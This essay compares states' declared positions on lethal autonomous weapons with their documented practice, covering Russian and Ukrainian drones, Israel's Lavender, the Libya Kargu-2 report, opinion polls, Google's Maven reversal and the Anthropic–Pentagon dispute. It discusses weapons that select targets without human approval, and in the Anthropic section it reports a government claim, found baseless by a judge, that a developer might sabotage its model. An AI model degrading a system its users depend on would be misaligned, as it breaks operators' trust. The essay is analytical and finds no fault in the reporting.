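Two newer Russian drones come closer to autonomy. Ukraine's military intelligence says the V2U attack drone navigates by comparing what its camera sees with stored photographs of the ground, so it doesn't need satellite navigation, which Ukraine jams. The agency says the V2U can also select targets, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The same article mentions the MS001, which Ukrainian air defences intercepted in the Sumy region. Ukrainian officers regard it as a version of the Shahed, the Iranian-designed long-range drone that Russia fires at cities. Both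 drones carry a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer made for robots and image recognition, and Ukraine found another Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile in August 2026. The computer gives a weapon enough processing power to recognise objects, but its presence doesn't show what the Russians programmed the weapon to do.

There is better evidence about a strike on 6 July 2026. A small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city near the front line, hit the wall of a building beside it and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian officers and drone specialists told the New York Times that nobody had been steering it. Operators had programmed the drone, a cheap model called the Molniya, to fly to the station, according to the summary in Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026). Near the station, software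 was supposed to look for a target it had been trained to recognise, probably propane tanks.

Several findings support this account. The Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The Russians hadn't encrypted the onboard computer, so the specialists could read its terrain images and code, which they say showed what kinds of object the software would attack.

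The missing antennas prove little by themselves because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone can fly a fixed route to a fixed point without a communication link and without choosing a target. The code is therefore the most important evidence, and the public depends on experts from a country at war with Russia to know what it contains. Nvidia confirmed only that the photographs showed its product. Times reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones that had failed to explode, but the article didn't show the wreckage of the one that killed people.

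*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this type, though in a Polish newspaper's version of her comment she added the condition that the findings hold up.

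The evidence that Russia is flying drones that pick their own final target therefore seems strong. The evidence that this particular drone did so is somewhat weaker, though still better than for any earlier killing on the public record.

Even if the Ukrainian account is right in every detail, the software was targeting a tank and missed; it did not select any person to kill. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to manoeuvre around the building. People had already picked a petrol station in a city, and a human pilot aiming at the same tank could have killed the same three people. The dignity objection, that a machine should not decide who dies, therefore applies less directly here than the headlines suggested, though the objection that such weapons are unreliable applies in full.

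Russia told the UN that human control was important and that each state should decide what form it takes. The drone has no antenna, so nobody can call it back after launch, but Russia could still argue that its operators exercised control when they set the route and trained the software. If that counts as control, Russia's stated position forbids almost nothing.

### Ukraine

Ukraine has moved in the same direction, and its steps are easier to follow because its officials and soldiers talk to reporters. It already uses software every day that takes over a drone only at the end of the flight. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack near the village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone crew was hiding in abandoned warehouses. After Russian jamming brought down two ordinary drones, a third pilot flew a Bumblebee, a small four-rotor drone. His navigator checked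 the picture against a map and confirmed the target, and the pilot flipped a switch to hand control to the software. The drone lost its link on the way down but still hit the building. The Bumblebee's maker counted more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025.

Humans made every important choice in that attack. The same article says drones under full human control still cause most of the casualties. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the roughly two million drones it produced, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. The share has probably grown, since a Ukrainian company now mass-produces a guidance module that costs $50 to $100.

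A CSIS report based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers found no weapon on the Ukrainian battlefield that independently finds, selects and attacks targets, according to an April 2026 article in The Decoder. In May 2026, Nick Brown of the defence information company Janes described to the BBC something that sounds very much like one. He said Ukraine can send Hornet drones by the hundred to an approximate area more than 100 miles off, where AI steers them into whatever Russian military targets they come across (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).

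The two reports may describe different moments, because the technology was changing quickly and interviews for a long report take time. Brown's description also doesn't rule out that someone watches the Hornets' video and approves each strike. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a Ukrainian specialist says the human role comes earlier. The operator guides the drone to the right area, and if the link fails, the drone searches for the target and identifies it by itself. He thinks the operator will remain necessary for years, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone could go wrong on the way and threaten civilians or its own side.

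Ukraine has gone further in occupied Crimea, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister for six months until President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him in July 2026. He told the New York Times that Ukraine had been testing a fully autonomous system there. According to the Ukrainian site Censor.NET's account of his remarks, the system attacked fuel stores and military vehicles and killed no civilians. The evidence is weaker than for the Russian strike, because an official is describing his own side's weapon and there is no wreckage or code to inspect. But officials seldom admit to something their critics would condemn unless it is true or they want to worry the enemy. Another Ukrainian site, Komentari, said in a single line that Ukrainian AI had killed Russian soldiers on its own in a "Terminator" mode. This is very weak evidence because it includes no date, place or named weapon.

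Ukraine's ground robots are so far among the least autonomous parts of its arsenal. In April 2026 Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry. In a comparable operation near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, operators steered the robots by remote control. Ground robots carried out more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026, but almost all the robots in use have a human operator, usually connected over Starlink, according to Military Times' *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (2026).

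Fedorov wants to change this. In September he launched an "Army of Robots" in Lviv, which is to fund start-ups, run its own companies and test machines with troops. He set a six-month deadline for the first confirmed battlefield result from a roughly humanlike robot, which, according to NDTV's *In 'Avengers: Age Of Ultron' Moment, Ukraine Launches 'Army Of Robots'* (2026), means killing an enemy soldier. Within a year, he wants an assault in which robots do the most dangerous work with no infantry beside them.

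It isn't clear how autonomous these robots will be. NDTV quotes the project's website as calling for "full autonomy", while the launch video says people will control the systems "from a safe distance". Fedorov has elsewhere described remote control as a step toward full autonomy, according to the Ukrainian site Obozrevatel. He launched the plan after leaving the government and is now a political rival of Zelensky, so his deadlines don't bind the Ukrainian state.

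Fedorov's reasoning is still relevant because he shaped much of Ukraine's drone programme. He told the Washington Post that Ukraine's first concern was survival, and that it had to develop the weapons first and regulate them afterwards. Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA* reports that his main fear was that Russia would build drones with no communication links. That fear is very close to the original worry about moral disadvantage. But Fedorov wanted the weapons because they save Ukrainian soldiers' lives, and he would presumably want them even if Russia had none. He didn't say that Russia was forcing Ukraine to abandon its scruples.

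Russia and Ukraine are the closest available case to a controlled comparison. They fight on the same ground, jam each other's radios and adapt each other's ideas, but their positions on a treaty differ. They have ended up with similar software. Their targets differ more clearly. By Ukrainian accounts, Russia aimed at petrol stations in a city, while Ukraine aimed at fuel stores and military vehicles. If those accounts are fair, any moral difference between the two armies shows in their choice of targets, which people still make, and hardly at all in how much they leave to machines.

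### Israel and Lavender

Israel refuses binding rules, and of the states discussed here it has the longest public record of building weapons that such rules might cover. Its Harpy drone, which attacks radars, needs no approval after launch. With a later drone, the Harop, an operator can watch the camera feed, choose the target and break off the attack. The newer model gave humans more control, probably for the practical reason that a drone can identify a radar by its signal, whereas somebody has to look at a vehicle or a building to know whose it is.

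In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, Israeli targeting software that isn't itself a weapon. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each name before approving an air strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew the software was wrong in about one case in ten.

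The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts compare sources of intelligence. No outsider has published an audit that would settle the matter. The officers' account is detailed and came from several people, but they were anonymous, and the figures for time and error may not apply to the whole army or the whole war.

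Both sides agree that a human approved each target, which makes Lavender a decision-support system that a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover. If the officers were right, though, the approval was close to a formality, much as it was for the convoy commanders in Iraq who followed their program's advice about safe roads. An error rate of one in ten across 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked as targets. Because Lavender produced lists of people, anyone who objects to a machine deciding who dies has at least as much reason to worry about it as about the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, which had no human in the loop but was looking for a tank.

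### Turkey and the Libya report

For several years the standard example of a robot that had killed someone came from Libya. In 2020 Turkey was backing the government in Tripoli against Khalifa Haftar, whose forces were retreating from the city. A UN panel of experts that monitors the arms embargo on Libya reported in March 2021 that drones and autonomous weapons had hunted down the retreating convoys. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors and an explosive charge, among these weapons, and said the operators had programmed such weapons to attack without any data link.

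The panel didn't report that anyone died in an attack by a Kargu-2 acting alone, though news outlets read the passage as describing the first time a machine had killed a person on its own initiative. The panel listed the Kargu-2 together with other drones, so readers can't tell from the passage which weapon struck which convoy. The statement about programming could describe only what the weapon was able to do, and the panel published no logs or code to show that anyone had used the capability.

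The maker, the Turkish company STM, had advertised the drone's autonomy and its use of machine learning. After the headlines, its chief executive said that the Kargu could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had reason to impress customers and to reassure governments, so neither statement is strong evidence. The panel showed, by the standard set out above, that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. An attack without human approval is possible but unverified, and the evidence for it is clearly weaker than for Zaporizhzhia, where specialists say they read the code.

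Turkey reportedly resisted binding regulation in 2026, so its drone exports at least don't contradict its official position. The government has never said it let a Kargu choose its own targets, so the Libya case can't show that Turkey had no moral qualms about doing so.

### South Korea, China and the United States

South Korea, which has one of the most heavily armed borders in the world, has used robotic sentry guns since about 2010. The best-known model, the SGR-A1, can detect people in the demilitarised zone. Reports have disagreed for years over whether it has a mode that lets it fire without permission, and nobody has shown that it ever did so. DoDAAM, the maker of another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically. Customers asked for safeguards, so the company changed the gun to require a person to unlock it and approve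 the shot. According to a DoDAAM engineer, the buyers worried that the gun might make a mistake. This concern about reliability doesn't show that they thought it wrong in itself for a machine to kill.

The public evidence on China mostly concerns its ambitions. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) mention reported advances in autonomous ground vehicles and the 2017 national AI plan. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes. This is a rival government's account of advertising claims, and doesn't show that the Chinese army owns such a drone or that the drone works. The best-established Chinese weapon of this kind is still Harpy.

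China's proposed ban on use would not have stopped the strike in Zaporizhzhia. A Molniya drone without an antenna meets part of the Chinese definition, since it is lethal and nobody can stop it after launch. But it searches for particular objects instead of attacking regardless of target, and it doesn't teach itself new abilities in flight. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, called it a preprogrammed tool that had learned in simulation to follow specific things. China could therefore support its own ban and still field the same drone.

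The United States has the most money and perhaps the largest gap between what it could build and what it has demonstrably used. Its best-documented automatic weapons are defensive: Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx, a gun that protects warships. There is no verified American attack on people without human approval. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. In autumn 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. According to C4ISRNET, the command is meant to address an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology. Both announcements show that the Pentagon wants more of these machines soon. But a drone can fly autonomously and still wait for a human before it attacks, so neither announcement establishes whether the machines will fire without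 permission.

### Supporters of a treaty who own such weapons

According to Bode and Huelss, thirty states had called for a ban by January 2021, including Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Iraq, Mexico, Pakistan and China, though China's call covered only use. Chile has the clearest conflict between its stated position and its purchases, because it bought Harpy, a weapon that attacks only radars. However, it did so before the campaign for a ban began, and the kind of treaty most supporters now want might still allow such a weapon.

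In September 2026, Norway asked for a mandate to negotiate. The Norwegian arms company Kongsberg makes the Naval Strike Missile, which uses an infrared camera to recognise a ship in the last part of its flight. People normally decide which ship to attack, so the missile resembles the Bumblebee more than Harpy. New Zealand also asked for negotiations and has put Phalanx on its frigates.

None of this is necessarily hypocrisy. Supporters of a two-tier treaty can reasonably expect that missile defence and guided missiles would remain legal, and a government can own a weapon while sincerely wanting everyone to give it up together. But Bode and Huelss argue that armies gradually establish what counts as an acceptable use of force through what they do, without any treaty or formal debate. If they are right, a state that buys these weapons while asking for limits on them is helping to make the weapons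 normal.

### Positions and practice compared

For each state, the table lists the weapon with the least human involvement, counting only weapons for which there is better evidence than the manufacturer's claims. The entries for Russia and Ukraine are less certain, for the reasons given above.

| State | Declared position on binding limits | Strongest verified system | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
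| Russia | Refuses them | Molniya drones with their own target recognition, on Ukrainian evidence | Humans choose the site and software chooses the object; no link after launch |
| Ukraine | Reportedly open to a protocol | Bumblebee; probably Hornet, on outside experts' descriptions | A human picks the Bumblebee's target; for Hornet, humans may pick only the area |
| Israel | Refuses them | Harpy | None after launch; attacks only radars |
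| Turkey | Reportedly resists them | Harpy, which it bought; Kargu-2 in Libya is unproven as an autonomous attack | None after launch for Harpy |
| South Korea | Reportedly resists them | Harpy, which it bought | None after launch for Harpy; no verified case of a sentry gun firing without approval |
| India | Voted against the 2023 resolution; wants more time | Harpy, which it bought | None after launch |
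| China | Supports a narrow ban on use | Harpy, which it bought and reportedly copied | None after launch |
| United States | Refuses them | Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx | A human watches and can intervene |
| Chile | Has called for a ban | Harpy, which it bought | None after launch |
| Norway | Wants negotiations | Naval Strike Missile | A human normally picks the ship; software recognises it |

Harpy appears in six of the table's ten rows. Its owners include Israel, which refuses a treaty; China, which wants a narrow one; and Chile, which asked for a ban. The United States, which voted against the October 2026 resolution, has a human supervise its best-documented automatic weapons.

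### What predicts development?

Moral position is the weakest predictor in this small group of states, and knowing whether a state wants a treaty tells you almost nothing about whether it owns a weapon that attacks without approval. The second premise of the claim about moral disadvantage was that moral differences change what states build and use, but there is little sign of that so far. Treaty positions are an imperfect measure of moral views, though, so a real effect could have been missed.

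Regime type predicts what states build and use little better than their stated positions do. Russia's drones fit Robert Work's prediction that authoritarian governments would drift towards full automation, but Ukraine, a democracy, was apparently running similar tests within weeks of Russia, and Israel, also a democracy, built Harpy. There is no publicly verified attack of this kind by China, the richest authoritarian state. In 2018, Brecher and colleagues expected Russia to field battalions of autonomous robots, but eight years later the best-documented robot assaults were Ukrainian, and people steered those robots by remote control.

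Industrial capacity predicts fairly well which states make sophisticated weapons, but a state no longer needs very much of it to acquire them. Israel has sold Harpy to countries that couldn't have designed it. The Russian drones use an Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, and the company says it can't track resold units. The United States also shows that capacity alone doesn't lead a state to let weapons attack people without human involvement.

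Being at war is the best predictor of the four, at least for the step from guided drones to drones that choose their own targets. Russia and Ukraine both took that step in the fifth year of a full-scale war, because each side jams the other's radio links and a drone that depends on its pilot often fails. UNN's article names electronic warfare as one of the main drivers of autonomy. In the Bumblebee's flight at Borysivka, for example, the pilot needed software because jamming had defeated the two drones before his. This explanation doesn't require either side to have weaker morals than the other. War probably also explains the reports about Lavender and Libya, since an army in combat wants more targets and faster attacks.

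Ten states are far too few to separate these causes reliably, and they aren't a random sample. War also affects what outsiders can see. Drones crash where the enemy can recover them, take them apart and show them to reporters, while Chinese or American weapons in storage leave no wreckage. Part of the apparent effect of war may therefore be that weapons used in war are easier to observe. The explanations also overlap. Israel has been at war, has a strong arms industry and refuses a treaty, and no statistical method can determine from one country which of these mattered.

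The cases also don't show whether a state's position or its weapons came first. A government may oppose a treaty because it already has the weapons, in which case its position can't be used to predict its arsenal. The most useful case would be a state that could build these weapons, believed it deeply wrong for machines to kill, and was fighting for survival against an enemy that used them. Ukraine meets the first and third conditions. It has voted for resolutions and may have been willing to accept a protocol, but neither is good evidence that it holds this belief, and its former defence minister wanted to build first and regulate later.

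## Do citizens, engineers and companies restrain democracies more than other states?

Governments need voters who tolerate their weapons, engineers who will design them and companies that will sell them. In a democracy, all three can refuse openly. So even if American and Chinese leaders held the same views on letting machines kill, American society might still restrain its army in a way that Chinese society can't. This is probably the most plausible version of the claim that moral scruples put some states at a disadvantage. It is true only if people in democracies object more, or have more power to act on their objections, and if those objections then affect the weapons.

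### What people tell pollsters

Ipsos polled 20,505 adults in 28 countries over the winter of 2020–21. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for the poll. Respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing weapons capable of "independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", unlike current drones, and then said how they felt about using such weapons in war. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports that on average 61% were against it, 21% were in favour and 17% had no opinion. One of the campaign's founders reports slightly different figures in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021), with 62% opposed and nearly 19,000 people surveyed.

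Majorities in Russia (58%), the United States (55%) and China (53%) opposed the weapons, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong*. Ipsos gives a margin of error of 3.5 points for samples of 1,000, the size used in China and the United States, and 5 points for samples of 500, the size used in Russia, so the differences among the three countries could be due to sampling error. When the same question was asked in 2018, opposition was 60% in China, 59% in Russia and 52% in the United States, according to Amnesty International USA, so Americans seemed the least worried of the three then.

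| Country | Opposed, 2020–21 | Government's position on binding limits in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 73% | Reportedly resists them |
| Norway | 67% | Wants negotiations |
| South Korea | 65% | Reportedly resists them |
| Brazil | 62% | Wants negotiations |
| Russia | 58% | Refuses them |
| Britain | 56% | Reportedly resists them |
| United States | 55% | Refuses them |
| China | 53% | Supports a narrow ban on use |
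| Israel | 53% | Refuses them |
| India | 36% | Wants more time |

Public opinion is weakly related to governments' diplomatic positions. Seven of the countries in the Ipsos poll called for treaty negotiations in 2026 (Belgium, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico, Norway, South Africa and Switzerland), and opposition to the weapons there averaged about 65%. It averaged about 60% in the seven that refuse binding rules or reportedly resist them (the United States, Russia, Israel, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey). India was the only country where a majority supported the weapons, at 56%, and its government has been among the main opponents of a treaty. But the gap between the two groups is small, and governments shape public opinion as well as follow it. The American and Israeli governments both refuse binding limits although most of their citizens opposed the weapons in the poll, which suggests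 that voters do not restrain democracies on this question.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a newer survey that asked about military AI more broadly. In January 2026, Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. They rated how appropriate six uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from software that studies satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the lowest average rating in every country, but that average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

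That result looks much more permissive than the Ipsos poll, probably in part because of the wording. Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system that attacks "enemy units", whereas the Ipsos question didn't specify the targets and mentioned that the UN was looking into the moral implications. People may well answer differently when they imagine a machine shooting at an invading army than when they imagine one choosing whom to kill.

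Only about 5% of the variation in support for the six uses was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Chinese and Taiwanese respondents were more favourable overall and distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses. But Taiwan is a democracy that expects to defend itself against China, so regime type doesn't explain what the two have in common. The survey left out Russia, Israel and Ukraine. The 5% also refers to all six uses together, so publics might differ more on lethal autonomy alone.

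### How firm the opposition is

Two-thirds of the opponents in the Ipsos poll said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Taken literally, this is the objection from dignity, and better technology should not weaken it. Experiments suggest that many people hold this objection less firmly than the poll answer implies.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter found in 2013 that about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, with the strongest opposition among active-duty troops (*How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*). Horowitz (2016) tested whether this opposition depended on context in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*. When he told Americans that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons, they became significantly more willing to develop them too. They were also more willing to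 use them if this would protect American soldiers. Horowitz later said in a talk that people's moral qualms go away "all of a sudden" once they hear that adversaries have the technology (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, The Colgate Maroon-News).

Carpenter objected to this in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Campaigners for a ban cite the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. Carpenter has a point, since what people accept after hearing about an enemy's weapons does not obviously reflect their conscience. But Horowitz's experiment seems more informative as a forecast of politics, because a government that wanted autonomous weapons would tell voters exactly what he told his respondents, and could do so without much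 evidence of what the enemy was building.

Information about accuracy changes people's minds even more. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group in Nigeria. A commander could strike a suspected training camp in a village with a remotely piloted drone or with one that chooses its own target. Without further information, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. When respondents read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous one doubled, implying a share of roughly 13%. When they read that the autonomous drone was even modestly less likely to make this mistake, the odds rose another tenfold, implying a share of around 60%.

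A small difference in error rates therefore turned support for the autonomous drone from a tiny minority into a majority. The initial reluctance seems to come largely from the belief that machines make more mistakes. In a separate sample of 300 Americans, people guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target 55% of the time and the piloted one 37% of the time. Telling respondents that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no measurable difference, although most people agreed that responsibility would be harder to assign. There was only limited evidence that concern for human dignity made people oppose the weapons. However, increasing the autonomous drone's accuracy advantage from small to large won over hardly anyone else, so accuracy was not the main issue for perhaps a third of respondents.

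The respondents took the error rates as facts. Nobody could do that in a real war, because the manufacturer would claim that the weapon was more accurate, critics would deny it, and the army would keep the data secret.

The same researchers, with Anja Dahlmann, have since run an experiment, *Mind over Metal*, in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, according to the summary in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than the others. This is the best evidence here for a moral difference between the Chinese and American publics, but Germans and Brazilians responded to the same considerations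 as the Chinese, and higher support could also reflect greater trust in technology. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, believing that AI is good for society was by far the strongest predictor of support.

### What a poll in Russia or China can show

People who live under censorship may not tell pollsters the truth. Researchers try to get around this with a list experiment, in which half the respondents see a few harmless statements and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on the sensitive one, but the difference between the two groups' averages shows what proportion of people agree with it. Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub tried this in Russia in spring 2022. When asked directly, 68% of respondents said they supported the war in Ukraine, but the estimate from the list experiment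 was about 53%.

Ipsos asked its question directly, so fear could have distorted the answers. Fear probably didn't inflate the 58% opposition in Russia, because the government was already resisting a treaty and a Russian who wanted to please it had no reason to oppose the weapons. The 53% opposition in China may be too high, because the government had called for a ban on the weapons' use, which made opposition the safe answer. The distortion may be small in both countries, since a question about hypothetical weapons is much less dangerous to answer than one about the president or a war.

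The samples are a clearer problem. Ipsos warns that its respondents in China and Russia were more urban, better educated or richer than the population, as were those in India and Turkey. The Russian figure also predates the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) doesn't cover Russia, so the series has no later Russian figure.

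Censorship also affects what people know. A Russian who has never read that a Russian drone killed a student at a petrol station has less reason to object to such drones. Someone who does object can do little about it, because since March 2022 Russian law has punished people for "discrediting" the armed forces. At best, these polls show that Russians and Chinese have reservations much like those of Americans. Neither these polls nor the American ones can show that such reservations restrain anyone.

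### Two opposite arguments from regime type

Robert Work predicted that authoritarian regimes would turn to automation because they don't trust their people. Machines would not refuse orders as General Xu Qinxian did in 1989, when he would not lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. A court-martial later sent him to prison. Jason Matheny, who became head of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 2022, has suggested a related possible reason, in remarks reposted on the blog chatainews. Autonomous weapons are cheap, so they may suit a country that has money and suppliers but few skilled people, which in his view describes wealthy autocracies better than democracies. On this argument, democracies also lose the old advantage of having soldiers who fight well because they believe in the cause.

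But a ruler who replaces doubtful soldiers with machines has to trust whoever writes the software, and a disloyal programmer could do more damage than a disloyal general. This concern is close to Mark Metcalf's view that the Chinese Communist Party's main fear is losing control. Xu's refusal also didn't save the protesters, because the army sent other units.

The opposite argument is that democracies have more use for machines, since voters punish governments when soldiers die. Horowitz's respondents became more favourable when the weapons protected American troops. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke used experiments to study how drones affect Americans' support for military action, and describe the effects as important but nuanced. Mykhailo Fedorov likewise wanted robots in Ukraine in order to save soldiers' lives. Russia, by contrast, has accepted enormous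 losses and replaced the dead with paid recruits, which suggests that its government feels less of this pressure.

If both arguments are right, both kinds of state automate, so the fact that a state builds autonomous weapons is no evidence for either argument. But the two motives favor different weapons. Concern about casualties explains why democracies like drones, which a pilot can steer from a safe distance, but it alone gives a government no reason to take the decision to kill away from the pilot. Distrust of the pilot does give it a reason, and so would explain full autonomy.

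Jamming makes this distinction harder to draw, because even a government that trusts its pilots may want such software once the enemy cuts the radio link. The software in Russia's newest drones is therefore no evidence that Russia distrusts its pilots.

### Google's refusal and its reversal

Engineers have power that voters lack, because few people can build advanced AI. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were less opposed to other military work, particularly logistics software. The general public makes a similar distinction.

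The first big test of whether such views could stop a military project came at Google. In April 2017 Robert Work, then still at the Pentagon, set up Project Maven to develop software that finds vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. When Google employees learned that the company had taken a contract for the project, thousands signed a letter in spring 2018 demanding that it stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

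Maven was a decision-support system that didn't fire weapons, so the Google employees were objecting to something much milder than an autonomous weapon. They succeeded in ending Google's participation, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In 2024 the software company Palantir received a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that had grown out of it. The protest changed who did the work and may have delayed it, though nobody outside the Pentagon could say by how much.

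The pledge lasted less than seven years, until Google removed the passage on weapons from its principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI division, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

Google's reversal comes closest so far to supporting the last premise of the claim about moral disadvantage, that whoever holds back eventually gives up the limit. Google mentioned competition between states when it dropped its limit, but its post didn't identify any weapon that a rival had built. It also had a motive unrelated to China, since Amazon, Microsoft and others were earning money from defence contracts. Because Google is a company rather than a state, its reversal gave the Pentagon another possible supplier but didn't show that the United States had been falling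 behind for lack of one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned autonomous weapons directly. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for military purposes since 2024. When the two negotiated a new contract, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic accepted military work in general but wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

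Anthropic said it excluded the weapons because current AI models are not reliable enough for them. Unlike the objection about dignity, this one would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* reports that the Pentagon responded by calling the restrictions unnecessary because law and military policy already covered the matter, and that Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. President Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy.

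If the Pentagon had no such plans, accepting Anthropic's clause would have changed little in practice, so the dispute was mostly about who decides. Critics sometimes underrate the government's case. Voters elect a government to run the armed forces and can replace it, but they have no such control over Anthropic. A commander also has good reason to worry about a tool whose supplier might object in the middle of an operation. But companies often refuse contracts, and a government that dislikes one supplier's conditions can buy from another.

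The government went further than switching suppliers. Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk, a label that normally applies to companies from hostile countries such as China. In a court filing, the government cited Hegseth's view that Anthropic couldn't be trusted and might manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic filed two lawsuits, MeriTalk reports, and called the measures illegal retaliation.

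On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, made under another statute, while it considered the case. The three appeals judges were far more sympathetic to the Pentagon than Lin had been, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026), though they agreed that the case needed a quick decision.

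In August Lin ruled for Anthropic again. She accepted that courts should defer on national security, but found that the government had acted to punish a critic and had no real evidence that the company could sabotage its model. She called the designation "illegal and baseless", according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. But Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, said afterwards that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. He may have been referring to the designation that the Washington court was still reviewing.

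No one has shown that the dispute stopped or delayed an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon did lose a supplier, but Anthropic had been willing to continue with everything outside its two exclusions. The Pentagon therefore lost more access to Claude through its own response than through those exclusions.

### What NSPM-11 requires of companies

On 5 June, while the lawsuits continued, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which turned the government's position into a general rule for suppliers. It tells national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system on which American personnel depend, unless the government knows and approves.

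A second provision requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. It also covers subcontractors, so Anthropic could not avoid the rule by supplying its model through a larger firm. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year at a time for urgent operations, testing and similar needs, but they must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

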